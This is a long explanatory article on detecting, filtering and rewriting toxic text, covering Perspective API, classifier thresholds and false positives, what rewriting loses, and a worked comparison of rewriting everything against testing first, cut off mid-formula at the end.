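# Filtering and rewriting toxic text: methods, and what is lost

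## What toxic text is and where it can be treated

Toxic text is writing that is rude, hateful, threatening or abusive enough to drive people out of a discussion. Newspapers and social networks find it in the comments readers post, and they often delete it. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also find it in the web pages a model learns from and in the sentences the model writes.

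Toxic text can be filtered or rewritten. Filtering means removing or withholding text that a detector flags. The detector is either a word list or a model that scores how likely a text is to be toxic. Rewriting, which researchers call text detoxification, means replacing a toxic text with a non-toxic version meant to keep the same meaning. Both methods can destroy harmless or valuable text along with the abuse. The risk is highest for text in minority dialects, about minority groups, or on topics that people discuss angrily.

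### The working definition

Most research takes its definition of toxic text from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that has run a free toxicity-scoring service, Perspective API, since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition spread with the service, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw will shut the service down on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the definition will persist in many of the datasets and detectors that researchers built with it.

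Jigsaw's definition combines rudeness with its effect of making somebody leave a discussion. Researchers dispute the effect, since some toxic posts hold readers' attention. Rival definitions also contradict one another, as Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues (2023) found across 23 papers in *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*. Jigsaw wrote its definition for comment sections, but Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, use almost the same wording for toxicity in the text that models learn from. The definition doesn't fit that text well, because much of it is web pages and books, where there is no discussion to leave.

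In practice, raters decide by vote whether a comment is toxic. In Civil Comments, a widely used archive of comments from news sites, paid raters labelled each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, counted a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters chose one of the two toxic grades. By that rule, 7.6% of 1.25 million comments were toxic. Two thirds of the comments had only four raters, so two votes were enough to label them toxic.

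Several categories overlap with toxicity, and a filter built for one will work poorly on another. Hate speech is narrower than toxicity. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) defines it as an attack on a person or group over a characteristic such as race or religion, so it always has a target. Calling a fellow commenter an idiot is toxic but isn't hate speech. Some hate speech contains no rude words and relies on the reader's background knowledge, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses it.

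Profanity is defined by word choice, and it can be hard to tell whether a profane phrase is toxic. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of toxicity among software developers, cites a programmer who called a technical chore a "pain in the ass". Some annotation guidelines would flag the phrase, but a colleague could easily read it as ordinary grumbling. Harsh criticism is also hard to classify. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) points out that severe but rational criticism can offend people without being toxic.

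Whether a text is toxic does not depend on whether it is true. "The Earth is round, you moron" is true but toxic, while "The moon landing was filmed in a studio" is false but civil. Low-quality text is not necessarily toxic either. Wang and colleagues describe quality filtering, the removal of duplicates and toxicity filtering as separate steps, usually in that order, in preparing text for a model. Online comments can also be harmless but add little. In *Classifying Constructive Comments*, Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues (2020) ranked sample comments by how much they contribute to a conversation, and put "Another wonderful read! Thanks Maggie!" second from the bottom, just above a plain insult.

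### How a language model learns and writes

A language model first learns from a training corpus, a very large body of text, much of it from the open web. Common Crawl, a public collection that many developers use, held around 250 billion web pages in late 2023 and was adding three to five billion a month (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*).

Software cuts this text into tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this across the whole corpus, a stage called pretraining. The procedure doesn't mark sentences as true or kind, so the model learns insults the same way it learns grammar and facts.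 Further training on smaller, chosen sets of examples then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developers want.

The model generates text using the same next-token prediction. Given "The water office billed me", it might assign high probabilities to "for" and "twice". The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. An insult appears when training and the preceding words together make it a likely continuation.

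Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text; lower is better. If the model gave the $N$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, the perplexity is

$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16, the square root of that is 1/4, and the reciprocal gives a perplexity of 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity is useful for measuring what filtering loses, since a model's perplexity on a dialect should rise if developers remove that dialect from the corpus. It does not measure toxicity, because a common insult is easy to predict.

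### Three places of treatment

Toxic text can be filtered in the training corpus, in a model's output, or among the posts that people publish. Researchers have used the same tool, Perspective, on all three. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues collected, 29 used it to filter training text, 61 to evaluate language models, and 50 to study online discussion.

A mistake has different consequences in each place. Developers filter a training corpus by machine before the model exists, and the corpus contains far more text than anyone could read. If the filter drops a harmless page, its author is unlikely to complain, and the gap can affect what the model later writes. Developers treat a model's output one answer at a time. The user may notice a refusal or an oddly bland reply, and the developer can often loosen the rule without retraining the model. If a harmless public post is removed or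 changed, its author can object or reword it.

Treating text in one place also affects the text in others. Developers collect public web pages for their corpora, so a comment that a moderator deletes today may be missing from a model's training data next year.

### Four operations on one comment

Suppose a resident posts this under a local news story: "The idiots at the water office billed me twice in March and still haven't answered my letter." The word "idiots" is an insult, but the rest is a complaint that a reporter or the water office could check.

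| Operation | What happens | What remains of the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | A moderator or a program removes the comment | Nothing |
| Hide or rank lower | The comment moves behind a click or far down the page | All of it, for the few who look |
| Steer generation | A model drafting such a comment picks "staff" where "idiots" was likely | Whatever the model goes on to write |
| Rewrite | The text becomes "The water office billed me twice in March and still hasn't answered my letter" | The double bill and the unanswered letter, without the anger |

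Deleting a toxic text takes little effort, and the result is certain. According to idw, a German science news service, *The Guardian* removed about 1 million of the 38 million comments that readers posted on its site between 2006 and 2024, for breaking rules that cover hate speech and threats, among other things. In a corpus, finer cuts are possible. Albalak and colleagues distinguish dropping a whole text from altering it, for example by removing single lines. Removing lines can save the rest of a long page that has one vile paragraph, but it does little for the water bill example, where the insult and the complaint are in the same sentence.

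Hiding a comment is reversible, and a site can combine it with a chance for the writer to revise. According to older documentation for Coral, a comment system for news sites, a commenter whose draft scores as too toxic gets a warning and may edit it. If the new version still scores too high, it stays off the page until a moderator accepts or rejects it. The rewriting is done by the commenter, who knows best what the comment was supposed to say. In a training corpus, the nearest equivalent to hiding is to include some kinds of text less often, so that the model learns less from them.

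Steering works only while a model is generating text, so it cannot preserve the facts in a comment that somebody has already posted. It also changes more than one word, because each token depends on those before it. A sentence that begins with "The staff at the water office" may end up leaving out the complaint.

A good rewrite keeps more of the original content than any other treatment, but a bad rewrite is harder to spot than a deletion. For example, "I have some concerns about the water office" is polite and reads smoothly, but it leaves out the double charge, the month and the letter. A reader who never saw the original can't tell that anything is missing. Researchers use the term "meaning preservation" for how much of the original content a rewrite keeps.

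### Thresholds and errors

A detector usually returns a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. Coral set its default at 0.8. If the comment about the water office scored 0.6, a site using that default would publish it as normal, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would stop it.

A false positive is a harmless text that the detector flags. For example, when Yue used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, as a detector, it labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic. Replacing "you" with "they" changed the label to not toxic.

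Recall is the share of toxic texts that the detector catches. If a page has 20 toxic comments and the detector flags 15 of them, its recall is 75%.

At the share of toxic comments that Yue reports, 1,000 comments would include 76 toxic ones and 924 harmless ones. A hypothetical detector with a recall of 75% would catch 57 of the 76. If it also flagged one in ten harmless comments, it would produce about 92 false positives, so most of the comments it flagged would be harmless. A lower threshold can catch more toxic comments, but it will generally flag more harmless ones too.

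### Harm and information in the same sentence

False positives are only part of the loss. Raters might well call the comment about the water office toxic. A detector that flags it would then be correct, but the town still would not hear about the double billing. Over-filtering happens when the loss of harmless or valuable text outweighs the harm that filtering prevents. Judging this requires knowing what the toxic texts contained as well as how many harmless texts were removed.

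This matters because abusive comments, at least on news sites, are not generally empty. Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017) asked paid raters to judge reader comments for toxicity and for constructiveness, meaning roughly whether a comment makes a relevant point and supports it. The raters judged 17.89% of the constructive comments toxic, compared with 21.42% of the others. Most of that toxicity was mild. Without the comments rated only "mildly toxic", the shares drop to about 2% and 6%, so the harsher comments did tend to be less constructive. The newspaper had also moderated the comments beforehand, so the worst were probably gone. Coe, Kenski and Rains (2014), in *Online and uncivil?*, similarly found that uncivil newspaper commenters were no less likely than civil ones to support their claims with evidence.

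The comment about the water office is an easy case, because a careful editor can remove one word and keep the facts. Kolhatkar and colleagues' ranking includes a harder one, a comment on the 2016 American presidential election that they class as both constructive and toxic. Its author calls Donald Trump a "misogynist, racist buffoon" and Hillary Clinton "craven", says that neither represents their gender well, and concludes that a better woman should stand next time. An editor could cut "buffoon" as abuse, but "misogynist" is both an insult and the writer's reason for rejecting Trump, so cutting it for politeness weakens the argument.

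## Deciding whether to treat all text: the comparison with boiling food

Any detector misses some toxic texts and flags some harmless ones. A website or an AI developer could avoid relying on one by treating every text, and a comparison with cooking makes this sound sensible. People boil food and water without testing each portion for germs. They lose some nutrients, but they are right to accept the loss, because testing every portion would be too much work and one missed portion could make somebody ill. Similarly, a program could rewrite every text politely. Most texts would become a little duller, but a detector's mistakes would no longer let abuse through.

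The argument works only for rewriting, since deleting everything would leave nothing to read. It is most persuasive where abuse and useful information are thoroughly mixed. In January 2020, people on 4chan, an anonymous forum where racist language is common, were discussing a new epidemic in China. Someone who wanted the news without the slurs could have used a program that rewrote the whole board, and would probably not have missed the original style.

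The argument has four premises:

1. A rewriter can separate the harm in a text from its value.
2. The loss of value is small, and it falls evenly on different writers and subjects.
3. Untreated text is risky enough to justify treating all of it.
4. Treatment destroys more harm than value.

All four hold for boiling water from a dirty well. They are less secure for other foods, and for text each one needs checking.

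### Separating harm from value

Boiling makes water safe because heat damages the proteins, cell membranes and enzymes of microbes, as DefeatDD, a campaign against diarrhoeal disease, explains. Water has none of these parts, so boiling leaves it unchanged. Boiled vegetables, however, lose vitamin C, because heat breaks down some of it and more leaches into the cooking water.

Boiling also leaves some hazards in food. Staph, a bacterium that can multiply in food left at unsafe temperatures, produces a toxin. According to *About Staph Food Poisoning*, by the US public health agency CDC, cooking can kill the bacterium but does not destroy the toxin, so contaminated food can still make people ill after boiling.

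Rewriting can fail in the same way. Suppose somebody writes of an ethnic minority, "Those vermin shouldn't get a vote." A rewriter might turn this into "Members of that community should not have the right to vote." This removes the insult but keeps the demand to take away people's rights, now in language that a detector is less likely to flag and some readers are more likely to take seriously.

Rewriting can also remove something useful along with the harm. The resident whom the water office billed twice had already written a letter and got no answer. The office can see from the anger in "idiots" how badly it has treated a customer, and this is less clear in a politer version.

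In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues asked language models to remove the sentiment of a text, meaning how positive or negative it is, while preserving its other content. Classifiers could still detect the original sentiment, and human editors struggled with the task too. Toxicity may be easier to remove than sentiment, because much of it is in single words such as slurs. But contempt that runs through a whole argument is more like sentiment, and the experiment gives reason to doubt that an editor can remove it without changing the rest of the text.

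### How much is lost, and whose text loses it

Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a post on writing with language models which holds that there are "no lossless transformations of natural-language text". On this view, every rewrite changes the meaning, and information is lost when the rewriter knows less than the author about what the author meant. That is a fairly good description of a program rewriting strangers' comments, but it doesn't measure how much is lost. The amount depends on the text. A note that moves a meeting to Thursday can keep its meaning through almost any rewording, but a single rewording may ruin a joke.

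Takshashila Institution's *What We Lose When AI Filters Our Perception* (2025) lists persuasion, style, tone and nuance as likely to be lost when AI breaks a text down into its facts. It also describes a "homogenising or blanding effect", which matters particularly for a policy of treating all text. Rewriting a single comment makes it plainer, but having one model rewrite every comment causes a further loss that a message-by-message count would miss: readers can no longer tell one writer from another, or a furious neighbourhood from a mildly annoyed one.

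The loss is also unlikely to be spread evenly. Two people who share a pot of boiled potatoes lose about the same fraction of the vitamins, but the loss from rewriting text may depend on who wrote it. *Technological Solutions to Online Toxicity* reports that biased datasets lead detectors to over-flag posts from minoritized groups, and a rewriter trained on similar data could alter those posts most. An average can hide this difference. If a rewriter destroys 10% of the value of 900 messages and 60% of the value of the other 100, the average loss is 15%, the same as if every message had lost 15%.

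Unlike food, text is easy to copy, so a site can show the rewritten comment and keep the original behind a click. A reader who suspects that something is missing can then check. This makes blanket rewriting easier to defend when a reader chooses it than when a site overwrites what people posted.

### How risky untreated text has to be

People do not boil everything. CDC's *How to Make Water Safe in an Emergency* describes boiling as the best way to kill germs in water, but the advice is for people who know or suspect that their water is unsafe, for example after a flood or a burst water main. People with a safe supply drink from the tap, because the supply has been tested even though each glass has not.

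Mass deworming is a closer medical equivalent of treating all text. Where intestinal worms are common, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends giving deworming pills to everyone at risk without diagnosing them individually. WHO's *Soil-transmitted helminth infections* (2023) reports that over 500 million children received treatment in 2021, 62% of those at risk. The years of healthy life lost to these worms fell by more than half between 2010 and 2019, while treatment programmes were expanding, although better sanitation may have contributed.

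This policy suits the disease and the drugs because the pills are cheap, teachers can hand them out, and side effects have been few and minor in millions of people. Diagnosing a person has also cost around ten times as much as treating one. Even so, WHO recommends treating all children only where it estimates that more than 20% of people had worms before treatment began, so the programme still needs a survey of the area, though it doesn't need to test each child.

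The two standard drugs also don't work against one species of worm, *Strongyloides stercoralis*, which infects an estimated 600 million people. Health workers often miss it because it requires different diagnostic methods. A site that rewrote everything could similarly miss politely worded hatred, and might stop looking for it.

Two features of deworming carry over poorly to text. For text, testing usually takes less computation than treatment, because a detector only produces a score, while a rewriter generates a whole new version token by token. The harm also builds up differently. WHO notes that people with only a few worms usually have no symptoms, and a few rude remarks in a long discussion may likewise do little damage, but a single credible threat can drive someone out.

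### A worked example

Whether treating all text removes more harm than value depends on how common harmful texts are, how much harm each one does, and how much value the treatment removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site receives 1,000 messages, each with 1 unit of value to its readers, and that 50 of them also do 10 units of harm each. Suppose also that rewriting a message removes 90% of its harm and 15% of its value.

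If the site rewrites everything, it prevents 90% of the 500 units of harm, which is 450. It loses 15% of the 1,000 units of value, which is 150. The net gain over doing nothing is 300.

Now suppose the site rewrites only the messages that a detector flags. The detector has a recall of 80%, so it catches 40 of the 50 harmful messages, and it wrongly flags 5% of the 950 harmless ones, or 47.5 on average. Rewriting the 40 harmful messages prevents 360 of their 400 units of harm (90%), and rewriting all 87.5 flagged messages loses about 13 units of value. The net gain is about 347 units, which is 47 more than from rewriting every message.

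The result depends on the detector's recall. If recall is $r$ and the false positive rate stays at 5%, the net gain from testing first is

$$450r - 0.15\,(50r + 47.5) = 442.5r - 7.125.$$

This equals 300, the gain from rewriting everything, when $r$ is about 0.69. If the detector catches less than about 69% of the harmful messages, the site does better to rewrite every message.

Other changes can also reverse the ranking. Each row below alters one number in the example and leaves the rest as they were.

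| Change to the example | Net gain, rewriting everything | Net gain, testing first |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 347 |
| Recall of 60% instead of 80% | 300 | 258 |
| Rewriting loses 5% of value instead of 15% | 400 | 356 |
| Each harmful message costs 5 instead of 10 | 75 | 167 |
| 10 harmful messages instead of 50 | −60 | 63 |
| 76 harmful messages instead of 50 | 534 | 531 |

With only 10 harmful messages, rewriting everything is worse than doing nothing. With 76, which matches the share of toxic comments that Yue reports for the Civil Comments archive, rewriting everything does about as well as testing first. A modest increase in the share of harmful messages, from 5% to 7.6%, is therefore enough to erase the advantage of testing in this example. The example uses invented values for how bad each outcome is, so it is not evidence for rewriting every comment on a news site.

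A recall of 80% with few false positives may also be optimistic. *Toxicity Detection for Free*, a 2024 paper on screening chatbot prompts, found that leading detectors had low recall when set to produce few false positives, which is a problem where toxic prompts are rare. A site with such a detector could lower its threshold instead of rewriting everything. In the example, missing a harmful message forgoes a net gain of 8.85, while rewriting a harmless one loses only 0.15, so it is worth accepting many false positives to catch a little more harm. If a lower threshold raised recall to 90% but caused the detector to flag 20% of harmless messages, the net gain would be about 370, better than either original policy.

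Rewriting every message has the same effect as setting the detector's threshold so low that it flags everything. Deciding between boiling and testing therefore means deciding how low to set the threshold, and the best setting may well be somewhere in between.

A rewriter can also include the test for whether a text needs changing. *UltraX* (2026) describes a program that cleans the web pages in a training corpus by deleting advertisements, navigation menus and gibberish. Every page goes through the program, but a page that needs no cleaning has to come out "exactly as-is, character-for-character". The language model that grades the results is instructed to count any unnecessary rewriting as a failure. Boiling is different because it heats clean water as much as dirty water.

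*UltraX* targets clutter, not abuse, but a toxicity rewriter could follow the same rule. If it still removed 90% of the harm, and lost 15% of the value of harmful messages but only 2% of the value of harmless ones, the net gain in the example would rise to about 424. The site would no longer need a separate detector, but it would still depend on accurate detection, because the rewriter would have to recognise nearly all the harmful messages itself.

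### Health metaphors and disputed judgments

Comparing the rewriting of toxic text to boiling food makes a decision about acceptable speech look like routine hygiene, and makes anyone who objects look careless about health. Nobody objects to killing germs, but people disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and the person who wrote it may have good reason to object to a rewrite.

"Toxic" is already a health metaphor. In *Health and toxicity in content moderation*, Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie (2023) examine the political history of the language of health and toxicity, its use by cultural elites, and interviews with volunteers who moderate Facebook groups. They argue that this language serves to justify interventions, and that it often obscures or sidesteps "the hardest problems in democratic governance", including who may set the rules for public speech.

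The interviews give the argument some support. Iyer (2024) reports in *Examining the Use of the Words “Health” and “Toxicity” in Content Moderation*, a summary of the research, that Facebook gives these volunteers power to remove posts and ban users but doesn't train them in how to decide. The moderators had no consistent definition of "toxic" and applied the word to an exchange, a person or a whole group. One associated it with masculinity, and another knew it only as a description of romantic relationships. A third could not explain why the team automatically refused certain posts, saying only that "we just know" they "will go bad". That intuition may be right, but calling the posts toxic makes it seem like a diagnosis.

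Volunteers without guidance are the most likely to disagree, so the interviews do not show that trained raters with a written definition would differ as widely. In *Toxic*, Maloney and Fathallah (2024) object more broadly to calling the internet as a whole toxic. They accept that misogyny and racism flourish online, but argue that the biological language implies a need for outside intervention and also serves questionable political ends.

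Food metaphors can also support the opposite conclusion. Grinnell College's *AI is an Ultra-Processed Communication Product* compares the output of chatbots with ultra-processed food, which large companies make from unfamiliar ingredients using processes that consumers cannot see. On that comparison, passing every comment through a language model would make what the public reads worse. Neither metaphor shows whether a given rewriter is more like boiling or industrial processing.

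Supporters of the boiling comparison can reply that a metaphor is harmless, and even useful, if somebody tests its premises. Research on misinformation offers a precedent. Gavi's *Book Review* describes how Van der Linden, who treats misinformation as a virus of the mind, built on the work of the psychologist William J. McGuire. McGuire hypothesised that warning people about propaganda in detail before they encounter it would work like a vaccine. Researchers can test this by warning some people and not others, and the result could show that the metaphor is wrong.

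Researchers can test the boiling comparison in a similar way, by measuring how much abuse remains after rewriting, how much of the content survives and whether some groups' texts lose more than others'. But no experiment can determine how many useful comments one insult outweighs, so whoever runs the filter has to choose the weight given to each harmful message, which is 10 here. The people whose comments the filter changes can only argue with that choice if the operator publishes it.

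## Detecting toxic text and setting the threshold

A site that filters or rewrites only some of its texts needs a detector to pick them out. The simplest is a word list. For the past decade, most researchers and many sites have used classifiers trained on labelled comments. Platforms are now turning to language models that apply a written policy.

### Word lists

A word-list filter splits a text into words, converts them to lower case and flags the text if any of them is on a list of banned terms. This is fast and takes little compute, and a moderator can always see which word caused the flag.

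A list containing "idiots" would stop the complaint about the water office and any reply that quoted the word to object to it, such as "Please don't call the staff idiots." It would let through "Women, back to the kitchen!", which *Redefining Toxicity* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) gives as an example of a toxic message in neutral words. Commenters can also avoid the list by writing "1diots". Adding more words catches some of these cases, but each new word has harmless uses too.

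### Trained classifiers

Jigsaw's Perspective API is a good example of how a classifier is built. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) reconstructed the process from interviews, documentation and published code. Jigsaw first paid crowd workers to rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation it came from, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. Later documentation, reposted on ModsysML's *Google* page, describes three to ten raters per comment and a label equal to the share who called it toxic, so a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic is labelled 0.6.

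Software then has to turn the text into numbers. Perspective's early models used a "bag of words", which ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" look identical. A later version replaced each word with a word embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words people use in similar ways. A classifier trained on comments containing "idiot" can therefore also give "moron" a high score. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single model for many languages that works on characters instead of words. It did better than strong alternatives on tests that included disguised spellings and hateful emoji.

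In the last step, a training program compares the model's score for each comment with the comment's label and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. After training on millions of comments, the model can score text that nobody has labelled.

A trained classifier can recognise some insults that no list contains, but it relies only on patterns in its training examples and often fails when meaning depends on context. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective scored counterspeech (replies that argue against hate) as hateful. It also over-flagged reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with affection or pride. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so abuse after that point did not affect the score.

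### Language models with a written policy

A language model can instead receive the rules together with the text. A site might write: "Flag insults aimed at a person. Do not flag an insult that the commenter quotes in order to criticise it." The model then generates a decision, often with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models of this kind. A developer can change what these models flag by editing the rules, whereas changing a trained classifier usually means collecting new labels and retraining it.

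OpenAI reports two drawbacks of policy-based models. They can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and they are slow and use a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's product launches. For topics such as self-harm, the company first runs a small, fast classifier with high recall and sends only the texts it flags to the slower model.

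Written rules can also leave hard cases undecided, so a site may want to give the model past decisions too. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested this with Jev and Laya, two models that accept rules and examples but return a choice or a probability instead of generated text. For each post, they usually supplied the five most similar past cases. These examples generally helped Jev, but they often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at separating harmful posts from harmless ones.

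Reclaimed slurs are hard for any policy to handle, because the same word can express friendship or contempt. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems based on language models, plus Perspective, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming its author belonged to that community. The systems' agreement with these judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was between −0.10 and 0.30, and was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, a model built to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

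Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some models and made others worse. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so much of the improvement came from greater leniency, which increases the risk of missing real abuse. Most of the tested systems date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But a site often doesn't know who wrote a post, and without that information even a person may be unable to tell which meaning the author intended.

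### How Perspective API became the standard

Perspective grew out of a meeting between a Jigsaw team and women who had been targeted in Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world. According to Rieder and Skop, the meeting led the team to see abuse as something that makes people give up on conversations, and Perspective's definition of toxicity is based on this idea. *The New York Times* later shared 16 million comments that its moderators had already judged.

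The service launched in 2017, the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. It was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers kept using it largely because other researchers did. Two prominent tests of language models, RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, relied on its scores, so anyone who wanted comparable results needed them too. It also did better than academic hate speech models in realistic tests, though its results were still poor.

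The scores estimate how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, not how severe it is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat. According to the documentation that ModsysML reposts, a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, which is true of few real sites.

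The difference can be large. Suppose a score of 0.9 really does mean a 90% chance of toxicity in a half-toxic dataset. Toxic comments are then nine times as likely as harmless ones to get that score. On a site where only 2% of comments are toxic, the odds that such a comment is toxic are

$$9 \times \frac{2}{98} \approx 0.18,$$

which is a probability of about 16%. A comment would need a score of 0.98 to have an even chance of being toxic.

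Jigsaw also retrained the model without letting users keep the old version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) shows that this changed research findings. Hartmann and colleagues recount that rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts texts with a later version changed about 10,000 labels from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. The number of texts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on HELM's toxicity test changed.

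Perspective API is now in its last weeks. Its closing notice says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has improved, and that Jigsaw won't help users move to another service. Some forums are switching to general language models, as *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for users of the Discourse forum software, recommends. One forum owner there complained that an older version of Google's Gemini wasn't good enough for their community.

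Hartmann and colleagues found no adequate replacement for Perspective in research. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and covers seven languages. OpenAI's free moderation service has fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it, just as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a written policy, but researchers who write different policies will measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can still check old results.

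### Is toxicity too vague to measure?

A new detector will have some of Perspective's problems unless someone decides what it should detect. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as a rude one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Its instructions to crowd workers, which Rieder and Skop quote, also covered comments "otherwise somewhat likely" to have that effect, even if they weren't rude. The labels therefore followed a broader definition than the one Jigsaw gave users.

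Raters also differ in ways that instructions may not remove. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds that a participant rated a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high if the participant identified as LGBTQ+, with other factors held constant. Participants who regularly saw others targeted were less likely to call a comment toxic, perhaps because they had become used to seeing it.

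Berezin and colleagues argue that words like "rude" and "disrespectful" are too subjective to measure, and that the field needs a better definition of toxicity more than it needs a bigger model. Readers will disagree, for example, about whether "I don't like you" is toxic. The usual alternatives also have problems, because a definition based on harm could include breaking bad news, and one based on hateful ideas could include legitimate political disagreement.

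They propose that speech is toxic if it causes stress by violating accepted morality and norms of communication in its context. Bad news causes stress but violates no norm, so it isn't toxic. A profane message in Chinese would count as low in toxicity if the recipient couldn't read Chinese. A website can't measure its readers' heart rates or stress hormones, so the researchers use replies as a substitute. Their measure, PONOS (Proportion Of Negative Observed Sentiments), is

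$$\text{PONOS} = \frac{\text{number of negative replies}}{\text{total number of replies}}.$$

A post with six negative replies out of ten scores 0.6. In the experiment, posts that scored at least 0.5 counted as toxic.

The experiment used 401,931 posts from r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a Reddit community whose guidelines encourage African American English. A language model judged whether each reply was negative. Because a site often has to judge a post before anyone has replied, the researchers also trained a model on the community's discussions to generate likely replies and calculated PONOS from them.

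They compared detectors by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either precision or recall is low. The model that generated replies scored 0.69, compared with 0.33 for Perspective, 0.34 for OpenAI's moderation service, and 0.33 and 0.35 for two versions of Detoxify. Without training on the community's discussions, the reply model's score fell to 0.27, so knowledge of local norms seems to have mattered a great deal.

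However, the comparison favours the new method because the correct answers came from PONOS, which the other detectors weren't built to predict. The experiment shows that a model can predict fairly well which posts a community will dislike, but not that those posts are toxic. A polite defence of an unpopular opinion could draw mostly angry replies, while a threat could frighten readers into silence. Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that PONOS misses harm that people don't respond to and that organised groups could manipulate it. They recommend using it to advise human moderators and warn against using it to remove posts automatically.

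Hartmann and colleagues suggest a less radical change. They want developers to state what a detector measures and for whom, to let it take account of the speaker and the conversation, and to make its score reflect how far people agree. This would make misuse easier to spot, though it would not produce one objective definition. Adjusting the threshold can't turn a toxicity score into a good measure of something else. In a study they cite of tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 for political incivility never rose above 0.33, whatever threshold the researchers chose.

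### How accurate recent detectors are

Published accuracy depends heavily on the texts tested and the definition of toxicity used. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for the larger model on an older OpenAI moderation dataset and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of messages that people sent to a chatbot. On a harder internal test, each text came with several policies, and the model judged 46.3% of texts correctly under all of them. Small errors add up quickly when every judgment must be correct. For example, a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would pass only 48% of the time.

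*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a small open model that screens requests to chatbots, and reports an average F1 of 90.9% across seven tests. The model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The paper attributes most of the apparent misses to mistakes in the test labels. These rates may not carry over to a discussion site, where the aim is to catch rude comments rather than requests for dangerous help.

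Results on public comments are mixed. In *No Note Is an Island* (2026), a study of reactions to crowdsourced fact-checks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an F1 of 0.805 for toxic comments. Simpler machine learning models labelled more than 99% of comments non-toxic. They were right about 79% of the time because most comments were harmless, but their F1 was only 0.010. All the detectors did poorly on comments that supported a correction while abusing someone, with an average recall of 36.4%, though there were only 67 such comments.

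*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fans of otome games (romance games aimed mainly at women), found a similar problem with OpenAI's moderation service. The service was 89% accurate on posts from the Chinese network Weibo and 95% accurate on posts from Reddit. But it caught only 12% of the toxic posts on Weibo and 6% on Reddit, so a site that chose it for its accuracy would miss most of the abuse.

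### Why most flags can be wrong

The rarer toxic comments are, the larger the share of a given detector's flags that are wrong. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 comments, of which 2% are toxic, and its detector flags 90% of the toxic comments and 5% of the harmless ones.

There are 20,000 toxic comments, and the detector catches 18,000 of them. There are 980,000 harmless comments, and it flags 49,000 of those. Of the 67,000 flagged comments, only 27% are toxic. In general, if a share $b$ of comments is toxic, recall is $r$ and the false positive rate is $f$, then

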